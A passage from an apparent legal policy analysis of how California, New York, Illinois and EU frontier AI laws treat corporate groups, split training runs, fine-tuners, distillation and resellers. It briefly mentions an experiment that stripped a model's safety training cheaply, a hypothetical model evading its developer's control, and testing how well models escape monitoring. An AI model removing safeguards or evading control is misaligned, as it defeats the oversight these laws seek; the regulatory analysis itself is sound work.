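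The federal appeals courts covering the three frontier states disagree. Those covering California and New York have used the four factors, while Illinois falls under *Papa*. State courts decide what state statutes mean, so federal precedents on Title VII would only be persuasive in a frontier AI case. (California's own courts used the four factors under the state's discrimination law in *Laird v. Capital Cities/ABC*, in 1998.) It is still quite possible that one group of AI companies would be treated as a single business in California and as several in Illinois, under nearly identical statutes.

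### Why the purpose of the law matters

The dispute over the four factors is about whether a test developed under one statute should apply under another. The Third Circuit reasoned that a generous test suits the Board because Congress meant its reach to be wide, while a strict one suits discrimination law because the 15-employee minimum exists to protect small firms. It drew on a law review note by Crandley, who argued that courts were wrong to use the Board's test in discrimination cases. Stephen Befort, a law professor, made a similar argument within labour law. He studied owners who run both a unionised company and a non-union one, and argued that the Board was judging them by doctrines made for other problems. His alternative would look partly at whether the owner had diverted work from one company to the other, and why.

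Congress, however, borrowed the four factors in 1991, when it amended Title VII to cover Americans working abroad for foreign companies that an American employer controls. It apparently did not consider them too vague for discrimination law.

Frontier AI laws resemble both kinds of statute. Their $500 million revenue threshold spares smaller developers, as the 15-employee minimum spares small employers. But *Papa*'s reasoning about rich owners can't apply to the AI threshold, because the legislatures chose to count affiliates' revenue. They evidently thought a lab with a wealthy parent could afford to comply.

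The argument for a generous test is stronger when the question is who must act, because a framework that binds only Lab works only if Parent cooperates. But judges had to fill a gap about affiliates in Title VII, and the frontier laws already have an express rule about affiliates, which covers only revenue. A judge could reasonably conclude that the legislatures had considered corporate groups and gone as far as they wanted to.

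### Regulations on family leave and plant closings

The US Department of Labor wrote the test into regulations in two other areas. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives workers unpaid leave, but it covers private employers only if they have at least 50 employees. The department's rule presumes that a company is a separate employer from one in which it owns shares. Whether they are instead an integrated employer depends on common management, interrelated operations, centralized control of labour relations, and the degree of common ownership or financial control, and no single factor is decisive. If the companies are an integrated employer, the employees of all of them count toward the 50.

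The WARN Act generally requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Under its regulation, whether a subsidiary is a separate employer depends on how independent it is, based on common ownership, common directors or officers, actual exercise of control, personnel policies that come from a common source, and the dependency of operations. The Third Circuit (2001) applied these factors when workers who had lost their jobs at Component Technology sued its lender, GE Capital, and held that GE Capital was not liable. The case matters to AI investors because lenders and large shareholders often have similar rights to get information and block major decisions.

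A regulation has an advantage over a court-made test because companies can read it before they choose a structure. New York's Department of Financial Services could copy the approach by listing the signs that several companies are one developer. Its power to make such a rule is less clear than its power to define "control".

### Ontario's related-employer rule

Ontario's rule is much simpler, and the province has made it easier to use. Its employment standards law sets minimum terms such as wages and leave, some of which depend on the employer's size. For instance, only employers with an annual payroll of at least $2.5 million must provide severance pay.

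Section 4 of that law allows officials to treat separate companies as one employer. *Who is an employer?*, part of Ontario's official guidance, quotes the older version of the section. Under that version, the companies had to carry on "associated or related activities or businesses", and their arrangement had to have the "intent or effect" of directly or indirectly defeating the law's purpose. Because of the word "effect", a worker could win without proving anyone's motive, so the section covered more than deliberate splits like the one in *Papa*.

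Ontario's *Fair Workplaces, Better Jobs Act, 2017* deleted the condition about intent or effect as of 1 January 2018, according to *Section 4* of the province's manual. Since then, related activities have been enough for companies to be treated as one employer. An employer can no longer defend itself by showing that it had good business reasons for the structure or that the structure did workers no harm. Companies treated as one employer are jointly liable, so a worker can collect unpaid wages from any of them.

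The amended rule is so broad that the province exempted itself. Ministries and public agencies carry on related activities, so without an exemption many of them might have been treated as one employer. A later government repealed much of the 2017 act in 2018 but kept this change, and as of 2023 Ontario's *Employment Standards Act, 2000* still defined "employer" to include persons treated as one employer under section 4.

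The change probably affected how workers prove their cases more than who wins them. Many workers complain about related companies because the company that hired them has no money left, and they could often have shown a harmful effect under the old rule. For a regulator, dropping the condition means fewer documents to find and less to argue over. The drawback is that related companies with an innocent reason for being separate can no longer rely on that reason to avoid being treated as one employer.

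### The tests applied to Parent and Lab

Suppose again that Parent owns 100% of Lab, whose model has crossed 10^26 operations. Parent's revenue already counts, so combining the companies would not change Lab's status. It would make Parent responsible too. (It could also affect whether two companies' training runs count together toward the computing threshold, which the next section takes up.)

In this example, Lab trains only on Parent's chips, and Seller sells nothing except access to Lab's models. Two of Parent's executives sit on Lab's five-member board. Lab has its own chief executive and bank accounts, and it hires, pays and fires its own researchers.

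Of the four factors, ownership and interrelated operations point strongly to one business, and management points there weakly. Control of labour relations, which usually counts most, points the other way. A court following *Schweitzer* could well hold that Parent and Lab are separate employers. That may be the right answer for a researcher with a discrimination claim, because Lab made the decision about her job, but a safety regulator could learn almost nothing from it.

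Under *Papa*, a court would also probably treat Parent and Lab separately. Lab's separate accounts and contracts make veil piercing unlikely, and its dependence on Parent's money doesn't change that, since Walsh also depended on Katy's money in *Papa*. Whether Parent split the business to avoid the audit duty depends on the companies' history. If Parent trained models itself until 2026 and then moved its researchers into a new company a month before the duty began, a regulator could use the kinds of evidence that *Nesbit* lists. Parent would answer that outside investors wanted shares in the AI business alone, which is a common and often genuine reason. If Parent had instead bought Lab as an existing start-up, there would have been no split.

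The remaining question is whether Parent directed the breach. If Parent ordered Lab to release a model before Lab had published its transparency report, Parent would have directed the breach itself, and *Papa*'s reasoning would apply. An order to raise sales by the end of the year would probably not be enough, even if everyone at Lab knew that it would make the report late.

With a 30% stake and vetoes, Parent may not be an affiliate under the statutory definition, so its revenue may not count. A court applying the four factors could still count it, since *Trevino* suggests that a company can be part of one enterprise without owning the other. A court following *Papa* and *Nesbit* would be less likely to. *Jenkins* suggests that Parent couldn't be liable for directing Lab unless Lab was its subsidiary.

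| Test | What a regulator would have to prove | Parent owns 100% of Lab | Parent owns 30%, with vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four factors | Companies run as one, with most weight on who controls staff | Uncertain, because Lab controls its own staff | Unlikely |
| *Papa* | A split made to avoid the law, grounds for veil piercing, or direction of the breach | Separate, unless Parent split off Lab to avoid the law or ordered the breach | Separate |
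| Ontario before 2018 | Related activities, and an intent or effect of defeating the law | Probably one, if the structure weakens the safety duties | Possibly one |
| Ontario since 2018 | Related activities | One | Probably one |

### Replacing control of staff with control of the model

Courts put control of labour relations at the centre because employment laws regulate personnel decisions. The frontier laws regulate decisions about models, so an adapted test should look at who makes those. Ball and Ramakrishnan trace the risks of a frontier developer to its training, testing, custody and deployment methods as well as to the properties of its models. That suggests a replacement factor with four parts:

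- Training: which company decides what runs to start, with what data and how much computing power, and can stop one midway?
- Weights: which company can copy or move the model, or give others access to it?
- Safety testing: which company chooses the tests, sees the results and decides whether a result is bad enough to act on?
- Release: which company can approve or block the release of a model, including for use inside the group?

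The other three factors could stay the same. The Fifth Circuit's question of who made the final decisions about a worker's job would become one of who made the final decisions about a particular model.

The substitution changes the result for a wholly owned Lab, because it no longer matters that Lab hires its own researchers. Suppose Parent's security team holds the weights and a committee at Parent must approve every release, while Lab runs the training and the tests. Parent then has the final say on two of the four matters, and all the other factors point to one business.

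A veto is weak evidence of control in company law, but it matters more for AI safety. Much of what a safety framework requires is that somebody be able to stop things, such as the release of a model that fails a test. If Parent owns 30% of Lab and can block any release, it holds the power that matters most in an emergency, so a regulator would have good reason to want Parent bound by the framework.

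One assumption behind the replacement factor is that the same company usually makes all four kinds of decision. One personnel office tends to handle hiring, pay and dismissal, but Parent might hold the weights while Lab runs the tests and Seller decides when to release. A court would then have to decide whether control of one part is enough. If the test required control of all four, a group could avoid it by handing one of them to Lab. If any one were enough, the test would cover a cloud provider that merely stores the weights, unless it distinguished storing a model from having the right to decide what happens to it.

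It also assumes that judges can tell a safety decision from a parent's ordinary supervision. A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars will need approval from any parent's board. If that approval counted as control of training, nearly every parent would fail the test, and the test would add little to a simple ownership rule. A workable version would depend on Parent's involvement in the details, such as choosing the tests for a particular model or overruling Lab's staff about a result.

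Access logs, approval records and allocations of computing time should show who decided what, much as the signed personnel forms did in *Trevino*. This evidence is harder to find than in an employment case, because a dismissed worker knows that something has happened and can sue to obtain the documents, while a skipped safety test may go unnoticed. A regulator may therefore have to start investigating without a complaint.

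A more serious worry is that this test might lead some groups to weaken central safety oversight so that their companies stay separate. A group that puts its best safety staff in one team at Parent, with power over every lab it owns, would look like a single developer, while a group that left each lab to manage alone would look like several. *Prince* contains a version of this objection. The court, quoting *Papa*, called it "nonsense" that a group should have to build firewalls between its companies to avoid liability. A rule-maker could reduce the problem by treating Parent's power to control safety decisions as enough to make the group a single developer, whether or not Parent uses it. A parent that owns all of Lab has that power whatever it delegates.

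Finally, someone would need the authority to make the substitution. The Board developed the original factors for its own cases, and federal judges adopted them to fill a gap in Title VII. A New York or Illinois court could tie the new factor to the statutory phrase "group of persons acting in concert" by asking whether the companies decided together how to train and release the model. California's act lacks that phrase, so a judge there would have to read an unwritten rule into it and would probably decline.

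## Dividing the training: fine-tuning firms and the computing threshold

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and this stage has traditionally used most of the computing power. Developers then turn the model into a product by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. Two companies can divide these stages. If Lab does the pretraining and Tuner does the rest, each may use fewer than 10^26 operations even though the finished model takes more in total. The affiliate rule doesn't prevent this, because it combines affiliates' revenue but not their computing power.

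### Whose operations count

Under the California and New York definitions, the 10^26-operation threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", in the wording Counsel Stack reproduces. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model that meets this threshold and the company itself "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on it. Illinois has no separate condition about the company's own use.

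Suppose Lab trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the threshold, and Tuner adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. If both stages count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the finished model is a frontier model, but neither company has reached the threshold itself. On a literal reading of the California and New York laws, the model then has no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report on it or tell the state if it causes a serious accident.

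Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the California bill was pending, takes this own-use reading. It stresses that the person who trains the model must also be the one who uses the computing power, and concludes that a company with more than $500 million in revenue can stay out of the law by licensing someone else's base model and customising it. It predicts that most large companies will do this for ordinary commercial reasons. A reader objected in the comments, asking why a fine-tuner shouldn't have to include the original training run if the count covers that run.

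The objection has some support in the text. The condition on the company's own use requires enough computing power to meet the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and those specifications include the original training run. The counting rule also refers to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the same developer trained it. On this whole-model reading, Lab's 9 × 10^25 operations count toward Tuner's total, and Tuner becomes a frontier developer.

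The own-use reading is still the better one in California and New York. Under the whole-model reading, which also counts other people's operations, anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically have "used" enough computing power, so that requirement would add nothing, although "intends to use" would still cover runs that are under way. Suppose also that a developer publishes the weights of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations, and a student fine-tunes it for an afternoon on one rented chip. Under the whole-model reading, the student would be a frontier developer and would have to write a transparency report, unless a court decided that the change was not "material". Legislatures that took care to spare companies with less than $500 million in revenue are unlikely to have intended that.

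Tuner faces more legal risk in Illinois, which has no own-use condition. The only question there is whether Tuner "trains" a frontier model, and 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning is a large amount of training.

### Tuner as an affiliate and as a stranger

Even if Parent owns all of both companies, that alone doesn't combine their operations. The legislatures included "together with its affiliates" in the revenue threshold but not in the computing threshold a few lines away, and a court would probably treat the omission as deliberate.

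A regulator would do better to argue that a company can use computing power through somebody else. Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, and nobody doubts that the developers are the ones using them. By the same logic, if Tuner does the last stage on Lab's instructions and hands the model back, Lab has used all 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The regulator could also rely on the words "intends to use". If Lab's own planning documents show a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations with a handover near the end, Lab intended to use that much from the first day, and its duties began then.

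The same argument may apply to Parent, which owns the chips. If Parent planned both stages and assigned each to a subsidiary, it is fair to say that Parent began the training and used the computing power. The case for holding Parent responsible is weaker when Lab trains the whole model, because Lab is then the obvious developer and the law works without holding Parent responsible too.

A court could also use the labour law tests to treat Lab and Tuner as one business. The deliberate-split test from *Papa* fits these facts well. If engineers stop a run at 9 × 10^25 operations, copy the weights to a sister company and resume the next morning on the same chips, the division makes little operational sense, which is the kind of evidence *Nesbit* lists. The case would be different if Tuner had spent years adapting models for hospitals with its own staff and data. In New York and Illinois, a court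 could also rely on the phrase "group of persons acting in concert".

Whichever argument succeeds, Parent's $3 billion in revenue makes the resulting frontier developer a large one, with all the heavier duties.

Suppose instead that Tuner is an unrelated company that downloaded Lab's published weights. Lab didn't plan Tuner's work and may not know about it, so Lab has neither used nor intended to use more than 9 × 10^25 operations. Tuner is a frontier developer only under the whole-model reading or in Illinois, and its own revenue determines whether it has the lighter or heavier duties.

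| How a court counts | Tuner under common ownership | Tuner a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's own operations only | Neither | Neither |
| The original run counts toward the modifier's total | Tuner | Tuner |
| Tuner did the last stage on Lab's instructions | Lab | Lab, if it hired Tuner |
| Both of the last two apply | Both | Both, if Lab hired Tuner |
| The companies are one business, or one "person" | Both, as a single developer | Very unlikely |

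Dividing the work could also add to Lab's duties, if Lab's base model is over the threshold on its own. A frontier developer must publish a report before it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, and *More on SB 53* raises the possibility that Lab would have to update its report whenever an outsider altered the model. That seems unlikely, because in the text the New York State Senate published, the duty arises when the developer deploys the modified version. If Tuner modifies the model and releases it, Lab has deployed nothing new. The post proposes adding a sentence to exempt developers from reporting changes by "unaffiliated" third parties. Limiting the exemption to unaffiliated parties would be sensible, since Lab could still be answerable for what a sister company did to its model.

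When a lab modifies its own model, it has more room to decide whether the change requires a new report. New York requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer makes that decision, so each developer proposes its own test of what counts as "substantially" modified.

### The European one-third rule

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. Lab's base model, at 9 × 10^25 operations, is at nine times the threshold. If Lab offers it in Europe, Lab has the heavier duties regardless of what Tuner does.

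Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. For Tuner, that threshold is 3 × 10^25, one third of the original model's 9 × 10^25.

| Tuner adds | Share of the original | Provider in the EU | Finished model | Frontier developer in California and New York, counting own use |
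|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 22% | Lab only | 1.1 × 10^26 | Neither |
| 4 × 10^25 | 44% | Lab for the base model, Tuner for the modified one | 1.3 × 10^26 | Neither |

If Tuner uses 4 × 10^25 operations, it has the duties of a systemic-risk provider, because the model it started from was already in that class. The Act's recitals limit a modifier's duties to the modification, so Tuner would, for instance, add information about its own training data to Lab's documentation instead of rewriting all of it. The larger figure makes no difference in California and New York, where, under the own-use reading, Tuner would be covered only if it used more than 10^26 operations itself.

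If a modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original systemic-risk model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24). This reverses the result in the first row of the table. Tuner's 2 × 10^25 operations are well under the threshold if Lab shares its figure, but about six times the threshold if Lab keeps the figure secret and Tuner can't estimate it. This gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure and developers that want customers a reason to share it.

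If Tuner works on Lab's behalf, the guidelines treat its work as further development of Lab's own model. If Tuner has Lab develop the model and markets it under its own name, Tuner is the provider of the whole model. Both rules make an internal split fairly pointless in Europe, at least for models of this size.

But splitting the training can work near the European threshold. If the example is a tenth of the size, Lab trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an independent Tuner adds 2 × 10^24. Lab is under 10^25, and Tuner is under one third of Lab's figure. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but no company is clearly the provider of a systemic-risk model unless the Commission designates the model as one because of its capabilities.

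A threshold set as a fraction also gives weak protection for the largest models. If a base model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a modifier could use 9 × 10^25 on it, as much as Lab's entire pretraining run, without becoming a provider. Successive modifications can also add up. If two unrelated firms in turn each added 2.9 × 10^25 operations to Lab's base model, the result would have taken 64% more computing power than the original, and neither firm would have reached the threshold. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could depart from it in an obvious case, and only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means.

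California nearly adopted a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. The final version of SB 1047, which was vetoed, also applied to a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. It would not have applied to the running example, because the base model had to be covered itself, with more than 10^26 operations. If the base model had used 2 × 10^26 operations, Tuner's 4 × 10^25 would have exceeded SB 1047's compute threshold but not the European one, because it is only a fifth of the compute used for the original model.

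### Products built on another firm's model

In March 2026 the software company Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2, then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A Cursor employee said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing power as the base had taken, which is nine times the European one-third line. If the base took, say, 5 × 10^24 operations, the finished model would have taken 2 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. On the own-use reading, neither company's figure would then be anywhere near what the state laws require.

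Composer 2 shows that the last stage of training can use most of the computing power. Yew and colleagues expected firms to argue about who the provider is, and judged by computing power, the provider here is the modifier, Cursor. Nothing suggests that Cursor chose this structure to escape regulation. Starting from a good open model saves money, so a regulator who looked for avoidance motives would find none.

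A firm can also change a model's behavior significantly with almost no computing power. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. The retraining must have used only a tiny fraction of the total computing power used to train the model, but it changed what the model would refuse to discuss. More worryingly, in a 2023 experiment Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A modification like that would fall below any threshold based on computing power.

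### Regulating the modifier or the original developer

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways for lawmakers to respond. It mainly covers the EU and the UK, and assumes that rules for the original, or upstream, developers already exist.

The most direct option is to put duties on downstream developers, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. Lawmakers could limit these duties to the modifiers most likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. They could also make the upstream developer responsible for what others may do to its model, by requiring safeguards that are hard to remove or limits on what customers can change. A third option is to add no new rules, but to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how the ordinary law on compensation for harm applies to modifiers.

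The case against imposing duties on modifiers rests mostly on who they are. They range from individuals to large corporations, are spread around the world and grow in number every year, so no single set of duties would suit them all. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Many modifiers also lack the access or information needed to judge the risks of a model somebody else trained. And society depends on modifiers for much of the benefit of foundation models, because the few companies that build them don't know enough about fields such as healthcare to adapt a model for every use.

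Regulating upstream developers also has problems. They can't foresee every modification, and if their safeguards fail, the regulator may have no power over the firm that defeated them. A developer that fears liability may also forbid harmless changes. Williams and colleagues still expect upstream rules to be necessary. They recommend voluntary guidance for upstream and downstream developers, requirements on upstream developers to reduce the risks from modification, and close monitoring of the downstream market, with targeted duties added if they prove necessary.

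These recommendations suit the stranger who downloads a model better than they suit Tuner. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the cost of 10^26 operations at more than $100 million in 2024, so Tuner's 2 × 10^25 would have cost over $20 million at the same rate. A firm that can spend that much can afford safety tests. If Tuner is Lab's sister company, it can also get whatever information it needs from Lab. Small size and missing information are good reasons for a spending floor like SB 1047's $10 million, but not for exempting a company like Tuner.

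Upstream rules also fail in the running example because Lab, the upstream developer, is under the threshold in California and New York, so nobody upstream would have a duty to control modifications. A state that relied on upstream rules would have to lower its threshold or count the computing from all training stages together.

The European approach is already a version of the targeted option. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to be in scope. Composer 2 is the sort of product that might bring its developer into scope.

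### Distillation and the clause New York dropped

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a large "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model, usually smaller, to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, training several of Alibaba's and Meta's smaller open models on about 800,000 examples it had produced with R1.

The student can gain much of the teacher's ability without inheriting its operations. Suppose Lab trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and a student from scratch with 3 × 10^25. The student is a new model with its own original run, and the state laws add earlier operations only when a developer changes a "preceding foundation model". So the student is not a frontier model. Lab is a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it can release the student without a transparency report. If Tuner trains the student, Tuner has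 no duties at all. The European count is a little wider, since it includes the operations used to generate synthetic training data, but it doesn't include those that trained the teacher. At 3 × 10^25 operations the student is over the European threshold anyway. (Some firms distil a rival's model without permission through false accounts, which the next section covers.)

The early version of New York's first bill that the State Senate published defined a frontier model as either one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power, or one made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model. A large developer would therefore have needed a safety protocol for its distilled models too, and could not have released one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

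The clause was narrower than it looks, because the bill's duties fell almost entirely on large developers. A large developer was a person that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, including one that cost more than $5 million. Lab's spending on the teacher alone would have met this test, so every student it made was covered. But an outsider that spent $20 million distilling Lab's model would not have qualified, and neither would Tuner, since the bill did not count affiliates' spending. Parent could have avoided the clause by having Tuner make the student, unless a court treated the companies as one person.

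The definition of distillation also had gaps. It covered only "supervised" learning that used a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. It would have excluded a model as large as the one used to train it and, arguably, a model trained by reinforcement learning, where the larger model grades the smaller one's answers instead of writing them.

The replacement act has no distillation clause. Its definitions follow California's almost word for word, and California never had such a clause, so New York probably dropped it, along with the $100 million cost test and the tougher ban on unsafe releases, when it adopted California's text. If so, the clause was lost in the effort to give developers one set of rules, and its removal is weak evidence that legislators thought distillation harmless. A court might still hold the change against a regulator, because it is hard to argue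 that the current text covers distilled models by implication when the earlier text covered them expressly.

### Staying under the threshold without restructuring

A developer has no need to divide the training if the whole model stays under the computing threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his statement covers models that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If so, Kaplan's figure is close to the count the state laws use. Kaplan said only "most," so the largest models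 may have used more, and Anthropic may well be a frontier developer because of them.

Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms. Some of the gains come after pretraining, in the stages that a group might hand to Tuner. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Models with similar pretraining loss can therefore differ noticeably in what they can do.

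The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. California's legislators foresaw that it would become outdated, so the version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model trained with enough compute that it would be expected to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, according to the Institute for Law & AI's paper. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced that test with the $100 million cost floor, which could only shrink the bill's coverage as computing got cheaper.

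A company that has crossed the threshold once keeps its status in California and New York, but most of its duties follow particular models. Suppose Lab trained one model, Old, with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, and trains another, New, with 8 × 10^25 in 2027. New may be the more capable of the two. With Parent's revenue, Lab is a large frontier developer, and in New York its position is this:

- Lab must keep and follow a safety framework that covers Old.
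- It must report serious incidents involving Old, and send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using Old internally.
- As long as it operates Old in New York, it needs a current disclosure statement on file and must pay its share of the regulator's costs.
- It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from Old or about following its framework.
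- It owes no transparency report or risk assessment for New, and if New evades its control and hurts someone, it has no duty under the act to report that.

Retiring Old would remove most of the items on the list, but perhaps not if the company kept a copy of the weights, since the definition of catastrophic risk includes the "storage" of a frontier model. California's protections for employees who report dangers apply to the company itself, and most of them cover frontier developers of any size, as Out of Control notes.

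The law already does not cover New, so Parent would gain little by moving it into a newly formed company that had never crossed the computing threshold. The threshold does more to release Lab from its duties than any restructuring could.

### Changing the threshold

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, but David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in November 2026 that a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations would raise costs for smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the cutoff. Kaplan's figures suggest that some leading models are less than ten times above it, which weakens the claim that the cutoff is far below the frontier. The concern about small firms is still fair, but a separate revenue or spending test can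 address it.

Kaplan would rather consider together what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much of the developer's own research is done by AI, with independent evaluators inside the company. This clearly helps with the Lab and Tuner problem, because the result of testing the finished model doesn't depend on how many companies trained it. But it leaves open which company must file the report.

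A capability test would also be harder to apply in advance, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. California's review of its definitions has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the question is, and whether outsiders can check the answer, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A count of operations works well for a company that trains its own model from start to finish, but less well for a company that modifies another developer's model, because it may need a count that the original developer has never published.

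A much smaller change would be enough for a split within one group. The legislatures could add "together with its affiliates" to the computing threshold, as they did for revenue. Lab and Tuner would then each be a frontier developer at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and each could easily get the other's figures. Splits between unaffiliated firms would still require something like the European fraction or SB 1047's fixed amount, and the change would not cover models that never reach 10^26 operations.

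## Resellers, cloud platforms and foreign subsidiaries

Many customers buy access to a model from a cloud platform, or from a smaller firm that has built an app on the model, and never deal with the company that trained it. A developer that sells this way keeps its duties under the state frontier laws, because those duties depend on who trained the model. But the firms in between have no duties under those laws, and they may be the only ones that notice when something goes wrong.

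### A sale through a cloud platform and a reseller

Suppose Lab licenses its model to a large cloud platform unrelated to Parent. The platform copies the weights onto its own servers and charges businesses for each request. One of those businesses is a reseller, a software firm that puts the model inside a research assistant for chemists and sells it under its own brand. A paint company buys the assistant. When one of its chemists types a question, the reseller's software sends it to the platform's servers and returns the answer, without using Lab's machines.

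| | Knows the final customer | Can monitor use | Can withdraw access | Must report an incident under the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | No | Only if the platform shares its logs | Can end the platform's licence, which cuts off everyone | Yes |
| Cloud platform | No, it knows the reseller | Yes, the model runs on its servers | Can close the reseller's account, which cuts off all the reseller's customers | No |
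| Reseller | Yes | Yes, if it keeps the questions that pass through its software | Yes, one customer at a time | No |
| Paint company | Knows its own employees | Its own employees' use | Can stop using the model | No |

Contracts can change much of this. Lab could require the platform to pass on logs or to close particular accounts on request. But business customers want privacy, and platforms use it as a selling point. In 2025 Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its platform for other firms' models, that the models' developers could not see their prompts. Some platforms instead forward each request to the developer. Lab would then see the chemist's question but not who had typed it, because the request would come from the platform's account.

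The last column follows from the definition of a frontier developer. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's reading of the amended New York act, companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers. California's and Illinois's definitions also depend on training, so the result should be the same there. Even a platform that trains its own frontier models takes on no duties for Lab's model by hosting it. Google, for example, has to report incidents involving its own models but not Lab's.

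This matters because New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the frontier developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose the chemist uses the assistant to make a toxic gas that injures 60 people, and the platform's logs show that the model gave expert help. The platform doesn't have to tell the state, and it doesn't have to tell Lab unless its contract requires it to. Lab's 72 hours don't start until Lab finds out. The state's new oversight office must also accept reports from the public, so the platform could volunteer the information, but its lawyers may advise against it for fear of lawsuits.

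Lab can't choose not to look for incidents. If it is a large frontier developer, its published framework must describe how it identifies and responds to serious incidents, and a framework that ignored its main sales channel would be obviously incomplete. But New York doesn't specify how good that process must be.

A group could exploit the same gap on purpose. If Parent puts Seller in the reseller's place, customers complain to Seller, and Lab hears only what Seller passes on. A regulator would have a decent argument under agency law, which generally treats what an agent learns in the course of its work as known to the company it works for. If Seller sells on Lab's behalf, its knowledge is Lab's, and the clock starts when Seller's staff find out. If Seller buys access and resells it on its own account, the argument is weaker, and the regulator would need to show that the two companies are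 one business. That argument isn't available for an unrelated platform, but Lab and the platform share control over the same customers, and labour law handles similar shared control over workers with its joint-employer test.

### Revenue that stays with the platform

Selling through an unrelated platform can also affect whether a developer counts as large. Suppose Lab is fully independent and customers pay $600 million a year for its model, all through a platform that keeps 20%. Under standard US accounting rules, Lab's revenue depends on which company is actually selling to customers. If the platform only arranges sales as Lab's agent, Lab has $600 million in revenue and a $120 million expense. If the platform buys access from Lab and resells it at prices it sets, Lab has $480 million in revenue.

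Lab keeps the same amount of money under either contract, but only the agency contract makes it a large frontier developer. The affiliate rule can't add back the missing $120 million, because nobody controls both companies. The range in which this works is narrow, since at a 20% commission customers can pay no more than $625 million. But a lab near the threshold could choose the contract that keeps it under, and the choice would look like an ordinary commercial decision.

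### Distributors and own-name sellers in Europe

The EU AI Act defines distributors as firms in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that make an AI system available on the European market. But their duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, a distributor must check that the provider has done the required paperwork, and it must hold the system back if it has reason to think it doesn't comply. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market generally becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

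General-purpose models have no equivalent rule. The reseller in the example neither built nor commissioned Lab's model, so putting its brand on the research assistant doesn't make it the model's provider. Lab remains the provider even if it sells only through the platform, because the European Commission's guidelines treat offering a model through a cloud service as one way of placing it on the market.

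Under the guidelines, if Lab clearly excludes the EU from its licence but the reseller builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the reseller becomes the provider of the model. So some company always has the duties, but it may not be able to carry them out. A small software firm that never saw the training data, for example, would struggle to assess a systemic-risk model but could be fined for failing to do so.

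New York has no such backstop. DWT reads the act as applying to frontier developers that make their models available in the state. A developer that really had barred sales in New York could argue that it doesn't make its models available there. If that argument succeeded, nobody would owe a transparency report, because the reseller that sold there despite the ban isn't a frontier developer. The argument would fail if the developer knew about the reseller's New York sales and kept taking the money.

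The EU also does a little more about incidents that only an intermediary sees. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to making it easier for downstream firms and users to pass on what they know, but this still puts no duty on the platform.

### The Singapore subsidiaries

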